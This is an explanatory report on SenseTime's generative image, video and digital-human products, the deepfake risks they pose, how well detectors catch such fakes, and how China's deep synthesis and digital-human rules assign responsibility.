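# SenseTime's image, video and digital human generators and the risk of deepfakes

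## What does SenseTime offer for making images and video?

SenseTime is a Hong Kong-listed Chinese artificial intelligence company that made its name with face recognition and other kinds of computer vision, software that identifies people and objects in pictures. Generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video, now brings in 79.9% of its revenue (2.33 billion of 2.91 billion yuan), compared with 17.1% for computer vision, according to SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Two years earlier the generative share was 60.4%, according to The Standard's *SenseTime still in the red by 24b yuan*. Generative AI revenue also includes language models and cloud computing, so these figures do not show how much the company earns from pictures and video. In the same half of 2026, SenseTime reported its first profit since listing, 617 million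 yuan, but a rally in AI-related assets covered its operating losses, according to The Standard's *Chinas SenseTime posts first profit of 617 million yuan since listing* (2026).

SenseTime makes digital humans on a dedicated platform, SenseAvatar, and its general image generators can also start from photographs of real people. A digital human is a computer-generated figure that looks, speaks and moves like a person, whether or not it copies a real one. A deepfake is a synthetic image, recording or video that falsely shows a real person saying or doing something. The same software can produce either, because they differ in whom they depict and whether they mislead.

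### From prompt to picture

SenseMirage, the text-to-image platform that SenseTime launched in 2023, uses diffusion models, which are neural networks trained to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program mixes random noise into a captioned picture at a random strength, and the network estimates the clean picture from the noisy one and the caption. The program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network can clean up a picture at any noise level, replacing lost detail with new detail that fits the caption.

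Generation uses that last ability by starting from noise alone. SenseTime's SenseMirage manual for programmers describes a setting for nearly every stage. The customer sends a prompt of up to 2,000 characters and, optionally, a negative prompt listing things to keep out of the picture. Software turns the words into numbers that the network can use. A random number generator produces the starting noise. A number called the seed determines that noise, so a customer who reuses the seed and the other settings should get the same picture. The network then estimates the finished image. Its first estimate is blurry, because pure noise contains nothing to recover, so the software removes only part of the noise and runs the network again on the result. SenseMirage runs 30 of these steps by default and 70 at most. The broad composition forms in the early steps, and details such as skin, hair and lettering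 form in the late ones.

Each step also includes a correction that ties the picture more closely to the prompt. The network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + s × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

At s = 1, the formula returns the estimate made with the prompt. SenseMirage sets s to 7 by default and allows values from 1 to 20. Higher values make the pictures follow the prompt more closely.

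A customer can also start from an existing photograph. The software adds noise to the photograph instead of beginning with only noise, and a strength setting determines how much the result can differ from the original.

### SenseMirage and its present status

SenseTime introduced its image generator, SenseMirage, on 11 April 2023 as part of SenseNova, its family of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which many products can be built) (SenseTime, 2023). The company advertised realistic lighting, varied styles and "6K" output, and the manual lists a maximum image size of 6,000 pixels a side. By July 2023, SenseMirage had reached version 3.0, and SenseTime had increased the model's size from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters (weights). The company said the larger model could produce photos with professional-level detail (SenseTime, 2023).

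From the start, customers could also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of new examples so that it learns a specific house style, product or face. SenseMirage supports a fine-tuning method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). As Hugging Face's *LoRA 低秩适配* explains, LoRA adds a small number of new weights to a model and trains only those, which saves time and memory and produces a file that is typically a few hundred megabytes.

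In the usual procedure, the customer collects pictures that share the feature to be learned and captions them, often with an invented "trigger word" that will later call up the feature. The training program adds noise to these pictures and corrects the network's estimates, as in the original training, but it changes only the new weights and keeps the base model's weights frozen. In SenseMirage, the customer then names the add-on in a generation request and sets its influence on a scale that runs up to 2, with 1 as the default. An add-on works only with the base model it was trained on.

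Two other functions in the manual put a real face into a picture without any training. One copies the facial features in a reference photograph into a newly generated image. The other is a face swap. The customer submits a base picture, the service returns the position of each face in it, and the customer assigns up to four replacement faces to those positions. A similarity setting brings the result closer to the reference face, although SenseTime advises against going above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. By default, SenseMirage adds a line stating that AI generated the picture. A face-swap request has no field for recording the consent of the person pictured, though SenseTime may well require consent in its contracts.

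It is hard to tell whether SenseMirage is still an active product. It appears in a Japanese advertisement, SenseTime's *画像認識のトップから生成AIの世界へ* (2024) ("From the top of image recognition to the world of generative AI"), and the company still had the manual online in June 2026. But SenseTime's business review for the first half of 2026 does not mention SenseMirage, though it covers the newer image models at length. The most likely explanation is that SenseTime maintains SenseMirage for existing customers and has moved development elsewhere.

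### SenseNova U1

That development now goes into SenseNova U1, which SenseTime released in April 2026. Earlier systems that could both interpret and produce images combined separate parts. A vision encoder, a network trained in advance to summarise images, handled interpretation. Generation took place in a compressed format, which a second network, the variational autoencoder (VAE), converted back into pixels. SenseTime argues that information is lost at each handover between parts. U1 has no vision encoder or VAE, and instead uses one network that takes in words and pixels directly and produces both.

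*SenseNova-U1* (2026), the company's technical report, describes the model's design. The model cuts an image into 32-by-32-pixel patches, so a 2,048-by-2,048-pixel image becomes 4,096 patches. It then combines patches and words into a single sequence. Every layer of the network has two sets of weights, one for clean material (the prompt and any pictures the user supplies) and one for the noisy patches of the image being generated. At every layer, the noisy patches can draw on all of the clean material, but not the other way round. When a user asks for an edit to a photograph, the model can therefore use the original's details directly as it generates the new image.

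The noise removal follows a variant of diffusion called flow matching, which has simple arithmetic. If x is the clean picture, ε is random noise and σ sets the strength of the noise, then the training program constructs the mixture

z = t·x + (1 − t)·σ·ε

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean picture). The network estimates x from z. The difference between that estimate and z, divided by the remaining distance 1 − t, gives a direction and speed of travel, and generation consists of following it in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1. Larger images get stronger noise: σ grows with the square root of the number of patches, so that a given value of t means about the same degree of damage at every resolution.

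SenseTime published the smaller U1 models with open weights, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. TechNode's *SenseTime open-sources 8B multimodal model with native 4K image output* (2026) reported the release of the successor, U1.5 Lite, in August 2026. SenseTime promises 4K output and better "identity preservation" in editing, which matters for deepfakes because it keeps a person in a photograph recognisable while the rest changes. Users can also mark the region to alter and supply several reference images at once. *商汤开源SenseNova U1.5-Lite-Preview* (钟, 2026) reports that the preview version of 3 August scored 4.37 on ImgEdit-Bench, up from 3.90 for U1, and 8.17 on GEdit-Bench, up from 7.47. Both benchmarks test image editing.

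The label "8B", for 8 billion parameters, understates the size of these models. U1 has 8.2 billion parameters for understanding and another 8.2 billion for generation. DiffSynth-Studio's *SenseNova-U1*, the manual of an open-source toolkit for running image models, puts U1.5's total at about 17.5 billion, which takes up roughly 35 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than ordinary consumer cards have. To run the model on smaller cards, the toolkit keeps most of it on disk and loads pieces when needed. It can then run on a card with 4 gigabytes, but more slowly.

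An official add-on speeds up generation further, by about twelve times overall. It cuts the number of steps from 50 to 8 and halves the work in each step by removing the need for an estimate without the prompt. DiffSynth-Studio also provides scripts for fine-tuning U1.5 on the user's own pictures. People can therefore generate and edit images on a home computer without SenseTime's servers, and SenseTime cannot screen their prompts or withdraw the model. Chinese law attaches duties to downloadable models too, but the company has no technical means of enforcing them on other people's computers.

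The newest open model is U1.6, released on 24 November 2026. It can check a picture after generating it and correct mistakes in the lettering. In SenseTime's internal user tests, the hosted version scored about 10% higher for overall beauty than its predecessor. 江 (2026) reviewed the model for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi in *商汤开源生图新模型！8B参数拍大片、做设计，还会自我纠错*, asking for portraits with windblown hair, uneven skin tone, unretouched skin and film grain, and was impressed by the results. The review used hand-picked prompts, so it cannot measure how often such pictures fool people, but it shows that users can now ask for the flaws whose absence used to give AI portraits away.

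U1 Pro, the flagship, is available only as a hosted service. SenseTime presented it in Shanghai on 18 July 2026. TechNode's *SenseTime releases SenseNova U1 Pro image model with up to 8K output* (2026) reported the production version in September, with access through the company's office assistant, Raccoon, and through an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. U1 Pro alternates between written reasoning and images as it works. According to company material in 日照新闻网's *大模型范式里程碑！商汤科技旗舰级“SenseNova U1 Pro”正式发布* (2026), it can go through dozens of rounds of generating, checking and correcting. It is meant mainly for commercial design, such as posters, infographics and architectural pictures.

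Most claims about the quality of these models come from SenseTime. The company says U1.5 Lite matches Google's Nano Banana 2 and U1 Pro matches OpenAI's GPT Image 2. It cites "third-party and customer evaluations" for the second comparison but doesn't name the evaluators. The one outside check is Design Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes, where 江 reports that U1 Pro ranks first among Chinese models on two lists. Those votes reward attractive design, which is different from a convincing likeness of a real person.

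### Video: Seko and LightX2V

For video, SenseTime's main product is Seko, which it launched in July 2025 for makers of short dramas and animated comics. According to SenseTime, version 2.0 followed in the week of 15 December 2025 and can produce a series of up to 100 episodes. Seko is an agent, a program that breaks a large task into steps and calls on other models to carry them out. It writes a script from the user's idea and turns the script into a storyboard, a shot-by-shot plan in pictures. Video models then generate the shots. The agent tracks which characters, locations and props belong together across episodes, so that a character can change clothes or make-up between scenes and remain the same character.

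Keeping a character's face constant is hard because a video model generates each shot afresh, and small differences add up. SenseTime's launch announcement, *Day 1*, describes two typical failures. The character may drift until viewers no longer recognise it, or the model may copy the reference picture so closely that the character looks pasted in and cannot change expression. To address these, SenseTime's SekoIDX adds "negative reference images" during the early, high-noise steps of generation. The company does not explain the mechanism, but diffusion models settle pose and composition in those steps, so steering away from the reference picture then should free the character to move, while later steps can still restore its features. A companion tool, SekoTalk, matches lip movements to speech for several people at once.

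SenseTime says that producing 50 episodes of a comic drama takes more than three months by traditional means, and that Seko cuts production time by 80 to 90%. By mid-2026, users were making 10,000 minutes of video a day with Seko, according to the SenseTime filing. Both are company figures, but the daily volume leaves little doubt that people use Seko for much more than demonstrations.

Such volumes depend on fast generation. Video models represent footage as tokens, small units comparable to U1's patches, and SenseTime puts a five-second clip at nearly 100,000 of them. In a standard design every token is compared with every other, which makes about ten billion pairs, many times over for each clip. LightX2V, SenseTime's open-source framework for running video models, reduces this work in several ways:

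- Distillation trains a second model to reach in a few steps the result for which the original needs many. SenseTime's version, Phased DMD, divides the noise removal into phases and lets different sub-models specialise in each.
- Sparse attention skips most of the comparisons between tokens and keeps those that matter most.
- A lightweight VAE shortens the conversion between the compressed format and finished frames. (Unlike U1, these video models still work in a compressed format.)

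SenseTime says LightX2V can generate a five-second video in under five seconds on a consumer graphics card. It reports generating 1.25 seconds of video per second of computing on foreign chips and 1.06 on Chinese ones. The announcement doesn't give the resolution, which heavily affects speed. It also compares these times with the "several minutes" that OpenAI's Sora 2 needed. That comparison is now dated, because OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would shut Sora down, according to Fudan University's *After the Wave* (2026). In its 2026 filing, SenseTime makes the more modest claim of a sixfold gain in efficiency for image and video generation.

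| Product | Input | Output | Who can use it | Hosted or downloadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseMirage | Text, reference pictures, face photographs | Images up to 6,000 pixels a side | Customers with an API key; current status unclear | Hosted |
| SenseNova U1.5 Lite | Text, one or more pictures | New or edited images, up to 4K | Anyone | Downloadable |
| SenseNova U1.6 | Text, pictures | Images, with self-correction of lettering | Anyone | Downloadable; also hosted as U1.6 Lite |
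| SenseNova U1 Pro | Text, pictures | Images up to 8K | Raccoon users and API customers | Hosted |
| Seko 2.0 | A story idea or script | Drama series of up to 100 episodes | Video creators | Hosted |
| LightX2V | A video model and a prompt for it | Video, generated faster | Anyone with a suitable graphics card | Downloadable |

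## How does SenseTime make digital humans, and how could they deceive?

SenseAvatar, which SenseTime launched in April 2023, makes videos of a chosen person speaking the customer's script. A speech model turns the script into speech in the person's voice, or the customer uploads a finished soundtrack. A video model then generates a face and body that move in time with the sound.

### The early method: minutes of footage

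At first, customers had to film the person they wanted to copy. *大模型赋能下的AI2.0数字人平台*, a white paper by SenseTime staff (Yang and Xu, 2024), gives the required length as two to five minutes of phone video. The customer uploads the footage, and software labels it and prepares it for training. The platform then trains a model on that one person to learn how their face, mouth and hands move when they speak. After that, the customer only has to write scripts. The platform can also draft the scripts and generate background pictures, and a final program combines the figure, voice and background into a video.

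Yang and Xu say this took less than 24 hours and cost a few thousand yuan, while earlier methods took between two weeks and six months and could cost a million yuan or more. They also claim a likeness of 90 to 95% and a lip match of 95%, without explaining how either was measured. The white paper names SenseTime the market leader on a scale its own authors designed, so its quality figures are best read as advertising.

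Copying a voice takes much less material, and a few seconds of sound can be enough. A speech model trained on many speakers can already reproduce how people pronounce words, so it only has to learn what is distinctive about the new voice.

### The 2025 method: one photograph

By 2025 SenseAvatar no longer needed footage. SenseTime's *Appearing on CCTV, Praised by Netizens* describes a version that turns one photograph and either a text or an audio file into a video within minutes. The company says most competing tools could only make clips of 5 to 10 seconds, while its own could make videos of over three minutes with the same face and background throughout. The user describes gestures in words, such as "waving hands", instead of relying on those in the footage, as the early method did. If the photograph shows several people, the user chooses who speaks.

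The smaller input matters more for deception than the longer output, because few private individuals have several minutes of clear, front-facing video online, while almost everyone has a photograph there. The system also accepts any audio file, so the voice can come from another source, including another company's cloning service.

Like SenseTime, the Chinese speech technology company iFlytek once needed video to make a digital human, about two hours of it, and now needs only a single picture, according to Xinhua's *Empresa china de IA, iFlytek, presenta su generador de humanos digitales* (2026). Its digital humans respond in real time and can pick up objects, drink and dance. *TalkVerse* (2025) released a model for making minute-long talking videos, together with the training data and instructions, so someone whom SenseTime turned away could use that instead.

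### How SekoTalk makes lips follow speech

SekoTalk, the lip-movement model in SenseTime's SenseAvatar and its video agent Seko, first uses a speech encoder, a network that summarises audio as numbers. The encoder produces 50 sets of numbers for each second of speech. Video runs at 16 to 25 frames a second, and video models usually compress it by packing four frames into one unit. Reducing the speech data to match would lose quick movements, such as lips closing on a "p". According to SenseTime's *25fps Inference and 3.5s First-Frame Latency*, SekoTalk keeps all the speech data and aligns it with the frames. At 25 frames a second, each frame is matched with two sets of numbers.

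The speech then influences the video by rescaling the values inside the network's layers. Earlier systems strengthened the effect of the speech with the same kind of correction that image generators apply to prompts. SenseTime says this required 50% more computing and could make faces look unnatural. When several people are in the picture, a mask determines which face responds to which voice.

The face and colours can drift over a long video. To limit this, SekoTalk generates the video in segments, starting each one from the internal data at the end of the previous one, and uses a reference picture to keep the face constant.

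SekoTalk generates 25 frames a second on a server with eight graphics processors, which is fast enough to show the video as it is being made. The first frame takes at least 3.5 seconds to appear, so SekoTalk suits livestreams better than conversations, where such a pause before each answer would be noticeable. SenseTime also offers a free demonstration site that makes two-minute videos with more than two speakers.

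### Who uses it

SenseTime's digital humans mostly answer questions and sell things. SenseTime says its first one in online marketing was Xiaoning, which presented Bank of Ningbo's financial products in a live show on 16 December 2022. The company has since published a client list that includes China's four largest state banks, two telephone companies, two education companies and two universities. Digital hosts also appear in thousands of livestream shops on Taobao, Meituan and JD.com. For cultural tourism, the company has made a digital version of the ancient sage Laozi.

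Yang and Xu describe one of the banking projects, for Bank of Shanghai. Nearly 30% of the people who use the bank's mobile app are over 60, and many of them found it hard to use. SenseTime spent six months building two digital employees that check balances, make transfers and explain investment products in ordinary conversation. This is a sensible use, but it also gets older customers, who are frequent targets of fraud, used to discussing their money with a synthetic face.

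The tools have recreated real people on television. At a 2025 gala on China's state broadcaster CCTV, digital copies of three singers performed beside the originals and sang in seven languages. On 31 December 2025, five business guests on another CCTV programme talked with their "past selves" in a video made with SekoTalk, according to SenseTime.

### The digital Tang Xiao'ou

SenseTime's best-known digital human is a copy of its founder. Tang Xiao'ou, a computer scientist and professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, died on 15 December 2023, aged 55. SenseTime's *Obituary* (2023) announced his death the next day. On 1 March 2024, the digital copy appeared on screen in business clothes at the company's online annual meeting and spoke to staff for nine minutes about the past year and the future.

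According to Zhu's *SenseTime founder 'revived' by AI technology*, SenseTime made the video with SenseAvatar. Luan Qing, who ran the company's digital entertainment business, explained the work to the Chinese press. Global Times' *Virtual human industry experiencing rapid growth, with China taking a lead* (2024) reports that the team first trained the model on Tang's appearance, including his clothes, movements and facial expressions. For the voice, they chose four or five clips of Tang speaking in different styles, each three to five seconds long. Finding good clips took a while, but the training was quick.

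At one point the digital Tang took a sip of water. The team had given the model footage of Tang drinking and marked in the script when it should drink. The speech also had Tang's humour and many of the filler words people use when they talk.

Many employees knew that Tang was dead but still believed the video was real, because they assumed he had recorded it before he died. They realised their mistake only when he mentioned *Yolo*, a film released in February 2024, according to *China's SenseTime Shocks Staff as Deceased Founder Shows Up for a Speech* (Liu, 2024). By these accounts, they recognised the fake from what he said rather than from a flaw in the picture or the voice. The evidence is anecdotal, and nobody counted how many people believed the video, but these were colleagues who knew Tang's manner, and many of them worked in AI.

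Luan told Liu that the "resurrection" was the company's collective decision and had started discussions about life, death and the ethics of technology. She also called it practical, since all of SenseTime's executives sometimes send digital versions of themselves to events. Neither account mentions whether Tang had agreed to it before he died, or whether his family had.

After the video, descendants of many dead celebrities asked SenseTime for digital versions of their relatives, according to Global Times. Luan said the company was taking a wait-and-see attitude and not actively promoting such avatars. But within weeks, SenseTime showcased a digital Qian Xuesen, the founder of China's space programme, in its white paper. The company had made the avatar from little more than ten seconds of historical footage and given it to a foundation for science education.

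### What could go wrong

Smaller firms have been much less hesitant to recreate the dead. In April 2024, around the festival when Chinese families tend their relatives' graves, Xinmin Weekly (2024) found sellers who would "revive" a relative from a photograph and a recording for as little as 9.9 yuan. One charged 199 yuan for a talking photograph of up to 30 seconds and 499 yuan to copy a voice from a minute of recordings. A company in Nanjing had completed more than 1,000 orders in about a year. A seller told Xinmin Evening News (2024) that sellers cannot confirm whether a customer has the right to use a photograph or what the customer will do with the result.

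Huang argues in *The Appeal Mechanism, Ethical Dilemma and Value Guidance of AI Resurrection* that such a video can harm the dead person's dignity and privacy, as well as the family. It may also harm the customer. Wen Hui Bao's *“复活”逝者* (2024) cites research suggesting that these avatars can interfere with grieving. Sellers who act without consent from the person or the family risk legal liability.

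Living people face other dangers, the most expensive of which is impersonation for fraud. In February 2024, Hong Kong police described a case in which an employee of a multinational company transferred HK$200 million after a video conference in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all fake.

A false endorsement uses a trusted face to sell something. Digital hosts already appear in thousands of livestream shops, so a fake celebrity would not look out of place. It can also be hard to prove whose face a video uses. In November 2026, for example, the studio of the actor Peng Yuchang objected to a short video whose main character looked and sounded like him. According to Jiang (2026), in *AI face blending makes it harder to trace unauthorized use, expert warns*, the discussion centred on face blending. This converts several faces into lists of numbers, takes a weighted mixture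 and generates a new face from it. Unlike a face swap, which has one identifiable source picture, a blend may resemble an actor without copying any single photograph.

Fake sexual images are easier to make than a talking video, because a face swap or an edited photograph is enough. SenseTime can refuse such requests on its own servers, but not when people run its downloadable image models on their own computers. False news needs a believable presenter or politician and a script, which a digital human platform combines. SenseTime suggests that news organisations use its tools for broadcasts in several languages.

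Fakes can also deceive facial recognition systems. Banks and government services often use these systems to identify people, and ask them to blink or nod to show that a live person is in front of the camera. In 2021, Shanghai prosecutors described how two people had got past such a check in a tax system. The pair bought photographs, animated them to blink and nod, and fed the videos to the system through a modified phone. They then issued false invoices worth about 500 million yuan.

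None of these cases is known to involve a SenseTime tool. A limited search of news coverage up to December 2026 found no harmful deepfake traced to a SenseTime product. This is weak evidence of safety, because reports of deepfakes rarely identify the software. SenseTime says that SenseAvatar checks identity and authorisation before anyone creates a digital human. In 2023 a state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, gave the platform its highest grade for trustworthiness, under requirements that SenseTime had helped to produce. SenseTime's announcement of the free SekoTalk site does not mention identity or authorisation checks.

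### Can detectors catch the fakes?

Detection software does well on the kinds of fakes it was trained on and poorly on others. In 2020, SenseTime researchers and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore released DeeperForensics-1.0, a set of 60,000 videos for training and testing detectors, made with 100 paid actors, according to TechNode. Its fakes were face swaps, in which most of the picture is real footage. A digital human made from a photograph is synthetic in every frame, so a detector's score on that benchmark is little guide to how well it would catch fakes made with current tools.

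*Beyond Face Swapping* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a newer test, DigiFakeAV, built from videos of this second type. It has 10,000 real clips and 50,000 fake ones. Five diffusion models made the fakes from still pictures and speech. Half of the fakes use a real recording of the speaker and half use a cloned voice. The researchers removed clips with visible lip-sync errors or drifting faces, and added noise and compression to imitate videos found online.

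They scored nine existing detectors by AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video. Guessing gives 50%. SSVF, which looks for mismatches between sound and picture, fell from 94.5% on an older dataset to 51.0% on the new one. The best of the nine, SFIConv, reached 71.2%. The team's own detector, trained on the new material, scored 80.1%.

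*HumanForge* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested why detectors fail. Its benchmark has 18,849 fake videos of people talking, moving and handling objects, made with more than ten generators. The researchers trained each detector on one generator's output, then tested it on fakes from that generator and on the 15 other sets of fakes. They measured accuracy, so the HumanForge figures below are not directly comparable with AUC scores.

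| Detector | Test and measure | Familiar or older fakes | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSVF | DigiFakeAV, AUC | 94.5% | 51.0% |
| SFIConv | DigiFakeAV, AUC | 100% | 71.2% |
| OmniAID | HumanForge, accuracy | 99.8% | 62.8% on unseen generators; 75.6% after heavy compression |
| Effort | HumanForge, accuracy | 99.7% | 60.7% on unseen generators; 75.8% after heavy compression |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the detectors learn fine pixel patterns specific to each generator. A new generator leaves different patterns, and compression smooths them away. General AI models that can interpret video scored 52 to 61%, little better than guessing. The test was harsh because the detectors were trained on a single generator, while a commercial detector would learn from many. Still, new generators appear constantly, and video platforms compress what people upload.

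Even a detector with 76% accuracy gives mostly false warnings when fakes are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 uploaded videos are fake, and that the detector is right 76% of the time about both real and fake videos. It catches 76 fakes but also flags 2,376 real videos, so only about 3% of its warnings are correct.

Neither benchmark includes a SenseTime generator, so nobody has published how well these detectors would recognise a SenseAvatar or SekoTalk video.

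SenseTime sells its own forgery detection as part of SenseTrust, a set of safety tools that also includes digital watermarking. SenseTime (2023) said that more than ten banks had built the detection into their security systems, and that its success rate in intercepting attacks was over 20% higher than the industry average. The company did not name the banks or explain how it calculated the average. It made these claims in July 2023, two years before SekoTalk.

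The company therefore sells both the generators and a defence against them, with banks among the customers for each. Making both can improve its detector, because detectors do best on fakes from generators whose output they were trained on, and SenseTime can produce as many examples from its own models as it likes. Those examples would help less against a fraudster who uses someone else's model. SenseTime also has a commercial reason not to publicise any fakes from its own products that its detector misses.

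## Who is responsible under China's rules?

China's deep synthesis provisions, in force since 10 January 2023, divide responsibility for a synthetic video among the company that offers the tool, the company that supplies its technology and the person who makes the video. Deep synthesis is the legal term for making text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes with generative algorithms, so the provisions apply to a harmless poster made this way as well as to a deepfake.

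The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the provisions together with the ministries for industry and public security. The official text, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), defines three roles. A service provider offers a deep synthesis service, a technical supporter supplies technology for one, and a user makes, copies, publishes or spreads content with it. A company's role depends on what it does, so SenseTime is a service provider when it runs SenseAvatar for customers, and most likely a technical supporter when another company builds an app on SenseTime's models.

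### What the provisions require

Most duties fall on the service provider. It must verify each user's identity, for example through a phone number, identity card number or company registration code, and may not let unverified users publish. It must also review users' inputs and the system's outputs, keep logs, and report illegal material to the authorities.

Article 6 bars everyone from using deep synthesis for purposes that other laws prohibit. It also bars providers and users from making or spreading false news, a term the provisions do not define. Anyone who republishes synthetic news must take it from a news organisation that the state recognises as a source.

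Article 14 requires the provider and the technical supporter of a tool that edits faces or voices to prompt users to inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's separate consent. Separate consent means agreement to this particular use, not just to general terms and conditions. The user must get the consent, and the article doesn't require either company to verify it. SenseTime says SenseAvatar checks for authorisation, which would go further than Article 14 requires. SenseMirage's face-swap request has no consent field, but it could still comply if SenseTime gives the prompt elsewhere, such as in its terms of use.

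Article 14 may also leave a gap, because it mentions only editing, while Article 15 covers both generating and editing. Animating a photograph of a real employee fits the word "editing" well enough, but blending several actors into a new face fits it less clearly.

Companies that supply models or other tools for generating or editing faces and voices must carry out a security assessment, either themselves or through a specialist organisation. Providers that launch a product or function "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilisation" must also carry out an assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The regulator's definition of this phrase includes short video, livestreaming and mini-programs. *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, by Wang and Yang of the law firm Guantao, advises companies to read it broadly, because almost any information service for the public could qualify.

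Technical supporters must also file. In the Chinese text, the sentence that extends this duty applies only to them. AGORA's English translation, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), is less clear because it names providers again in that sentence.

### What a filing shows

An algorithm filing shows that a company has described its system to the regulator, not that the regulator has tested the system and found it safe. Guangzhou's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a local government guide, lists the documents: a signed commitment, a statement of how the company meets its safety responsibilities, a safety report the company writes about its own algorithm, and the text for the public register. Under the algorithm rules the guide cites, a company must file within ten working days of starting a service, so the filing is not a licence to launch.

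News reports often confuse filing an algorithm with getting it approved. South China Morning Post's *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms* described an August 2024 list as approvals, while Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* more accurately called the same 487 entries filings. The list included an Alibaba algorithm that generates images and video for corporate clients, so companies file tools for business customers as well as consumer apps.

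Generative AI services for the public go through a separate and more demanding procedure under measures that took effect in August 2023. The provincial regulator passes these applications to the CAC. SenseTime's chatbot, SenseChat, opened to the public on 31 August 2023 after the authorities approved it (Ma, 2023, *SenseTime's large language model service open for registration*). SenseMirage became available to users in China the following month, according to SenseTime's *About Us*. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that SenseMirage went through the same process.

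It is unconfirmed whether SenseMirage, SenseAvatar or Seko appears in the regulator's lists. TechNode's *China's Cyberspace Administration launches register for AI services* (2023) reported 41 companies on the first list and named several large ones, including Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek, but not SenseTime. This is weak evidence that SenseTime was not on the list, because half the companies on it were less prominent. Customers can check more simply by looking at a company's website or app, where a company that has filed must prominently display its filing number with a link to the public record.

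### An example: the employee as presenter

Suppose that a clothing shop uploads an employee's photograph to SenseAvatar and uses the resulting digital human to present a livestream.

As the service provider, SenseTime has to verify the shop's identity, prompt the shop to obtain the employee's consent, and review the photograph, the script and the finished video. It must also keep logs, offer a channel for complaints, and label the output as AI-made. SenseTime needs a security assessment because the tool generates faces and voices, and it almost certainly needs an algorithm filing because the product is meant for livestreams.

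The shop is the user, and must tell the employee about the plan and obtain separate consent. An employment contract is unlikely to be enough. Huang Chunlin's *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, a law firm's guide for retailers, warns that even a celebrity's endorsement contract does not automatically allow a brand to build and operate a digital copy. Huang recommends a written authorisation that specifies the sales channels, products and period of use, whether the company may train the model further, and what happens to old videos and the model's weights when the agreement ends. Without that last term, the shop could keep using the digital presenter to sell clothes after the employee resigns.

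The shop also remains responsible for its digital presenter's sales pitch. Rules on advertising, pricing and unfair competition apply to it as they would to a human presenter's.

The streaming platform has few duties under the deep synthesis provisions if it only carries the broadcast, because it isn't a service provider unless it offers its own generation tools. Its duties come mainly from other rules, including the labelling measures, *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法* (2025). The provisions do require app stores to check whether deep synthesis apps have completed their assessments and filings.

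If the shop never asked the employee, the shop is mainly at fault. SenseTime would share the blame under the provisions if it had not prompted the shop to ask or had neglected its own checks. The provisions set no fines of their own and refer to penalties in other laws, but the authorities can order a company to stop registering users or suspend a risky service.

### How the route changes responsibility

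The roles become harder to assign when SenseTime does not run the service itself.

| Route | Likely service provider | SenseTime's likely role | Who can screen photographs and scripts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted app | SenseTime | Service provider | SenseTime |
| API | The company whose app uses it | Technical supporter | Both companies |
| Private installation | The customer, if it serves the public | Technical supporter | The customer |
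| Downloaded open weights | Whoever builds a public service; for private use, perhaps nobody | Unclear | The person running the model |

When SenseTime supplies its generators through an API, the company that runs the app deals with the end users, so it must handle identity checks and content review. SenseTime must still provide the consent prompt, assess its tool and file its algorithm. It could also screen every request, since the material passes through its servers, but the provisions require only the service provider to review content, which makes SenseTime's contracts important.

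If the company that runs the app relies on a generative model that has already completed its filing, it follows a lighter procedure. According to the Guangzhou guide, it registers its service with the authorities instead of completing a filing itself. Shanghai's local register grew to 211 services on 3 August 2026, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services taking total to 211* (2026).

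A private installation runs on the customer's own servers. The generative AI measures, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering a generative service to the public in mainland China. A bank that uses a digital human only to train staff should be exempt. If the same digital human answers customers' questions in the bank's app, the bank is offering generated content to the public and the exemption no longer applies.

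The measures may or may not cover an advertisement that the bank makes internally and then broadcasts, because the public sees the generated video but cannot use the generator. They define the service as providing generated "content" to the public, so a regulator could plausibly decide either way.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when a model's weights are open. If a company builds a public face-editing app on SenseNova U1.5 Lite, that company is clearly the service provider. SenseTime may be its technical supporter, even if the two have never been in contact, because the definition covers anyone who provides technical support for a service and does not mention a contract. The duty to assess face-editing tools also explicitly covers "models". If SenseTime does count as a technical supporter, it should assess U1.5 Lite before releasing it and tell users about consent, perhaps in the licence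 or the instructions.

When someone runs the model at home, no intermediary carries out the service provider's duties, which the provisions rely on to prevent and trace fraudulent videos. The user still breaks the law by making such a video.

The provisions are also limited to services provided in mainland China. Japanese law would normally apply to a customer who uses SenseTime's tools in Japan to serve a Japanese audience.

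### Newer rules for digital humans and dramas

On 3 April 2026 the CAC published draft measures on "digital virtual humans". It is unclear whether the CAC has since adopted a final version, so this report treats the duties in the draft as proposals. The draft covers digital humans that a person controls and those that software runs.

Article 7 of the draft would strengthen the consent rule. Any organisation or individual that uses sensitive personal information to model a digital human would have to inform the person depicted and obtain their separate consent. In the shop example, this would apply to the shop and arguably to SenseTime, which processes the employee's face to build the figure. SenseTime could no longer safely assume that prompting the shop to get consent was enough.

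The draft would also make the streaming platform directly responsible, along with the provider and the user, for keeping a conspicuous notice containing the words "digital human" on screen for the whole broadcast. As Huang points out, retailers design these presenters to look as real and trustworthy as possible, so customers may mistake them for people.

The draft covers the likenesses of dead people, which matters to companies that sell "revived" relatives and to SenseTime, given its digital Tang Xiao'ou. Article 994 of China's Civil Code already lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue over harm to that person's name, likeness or reputation. This helps a family that objects to a video, but it doesn't resolve disagreements within a family or establish what the dead person would have wanted.

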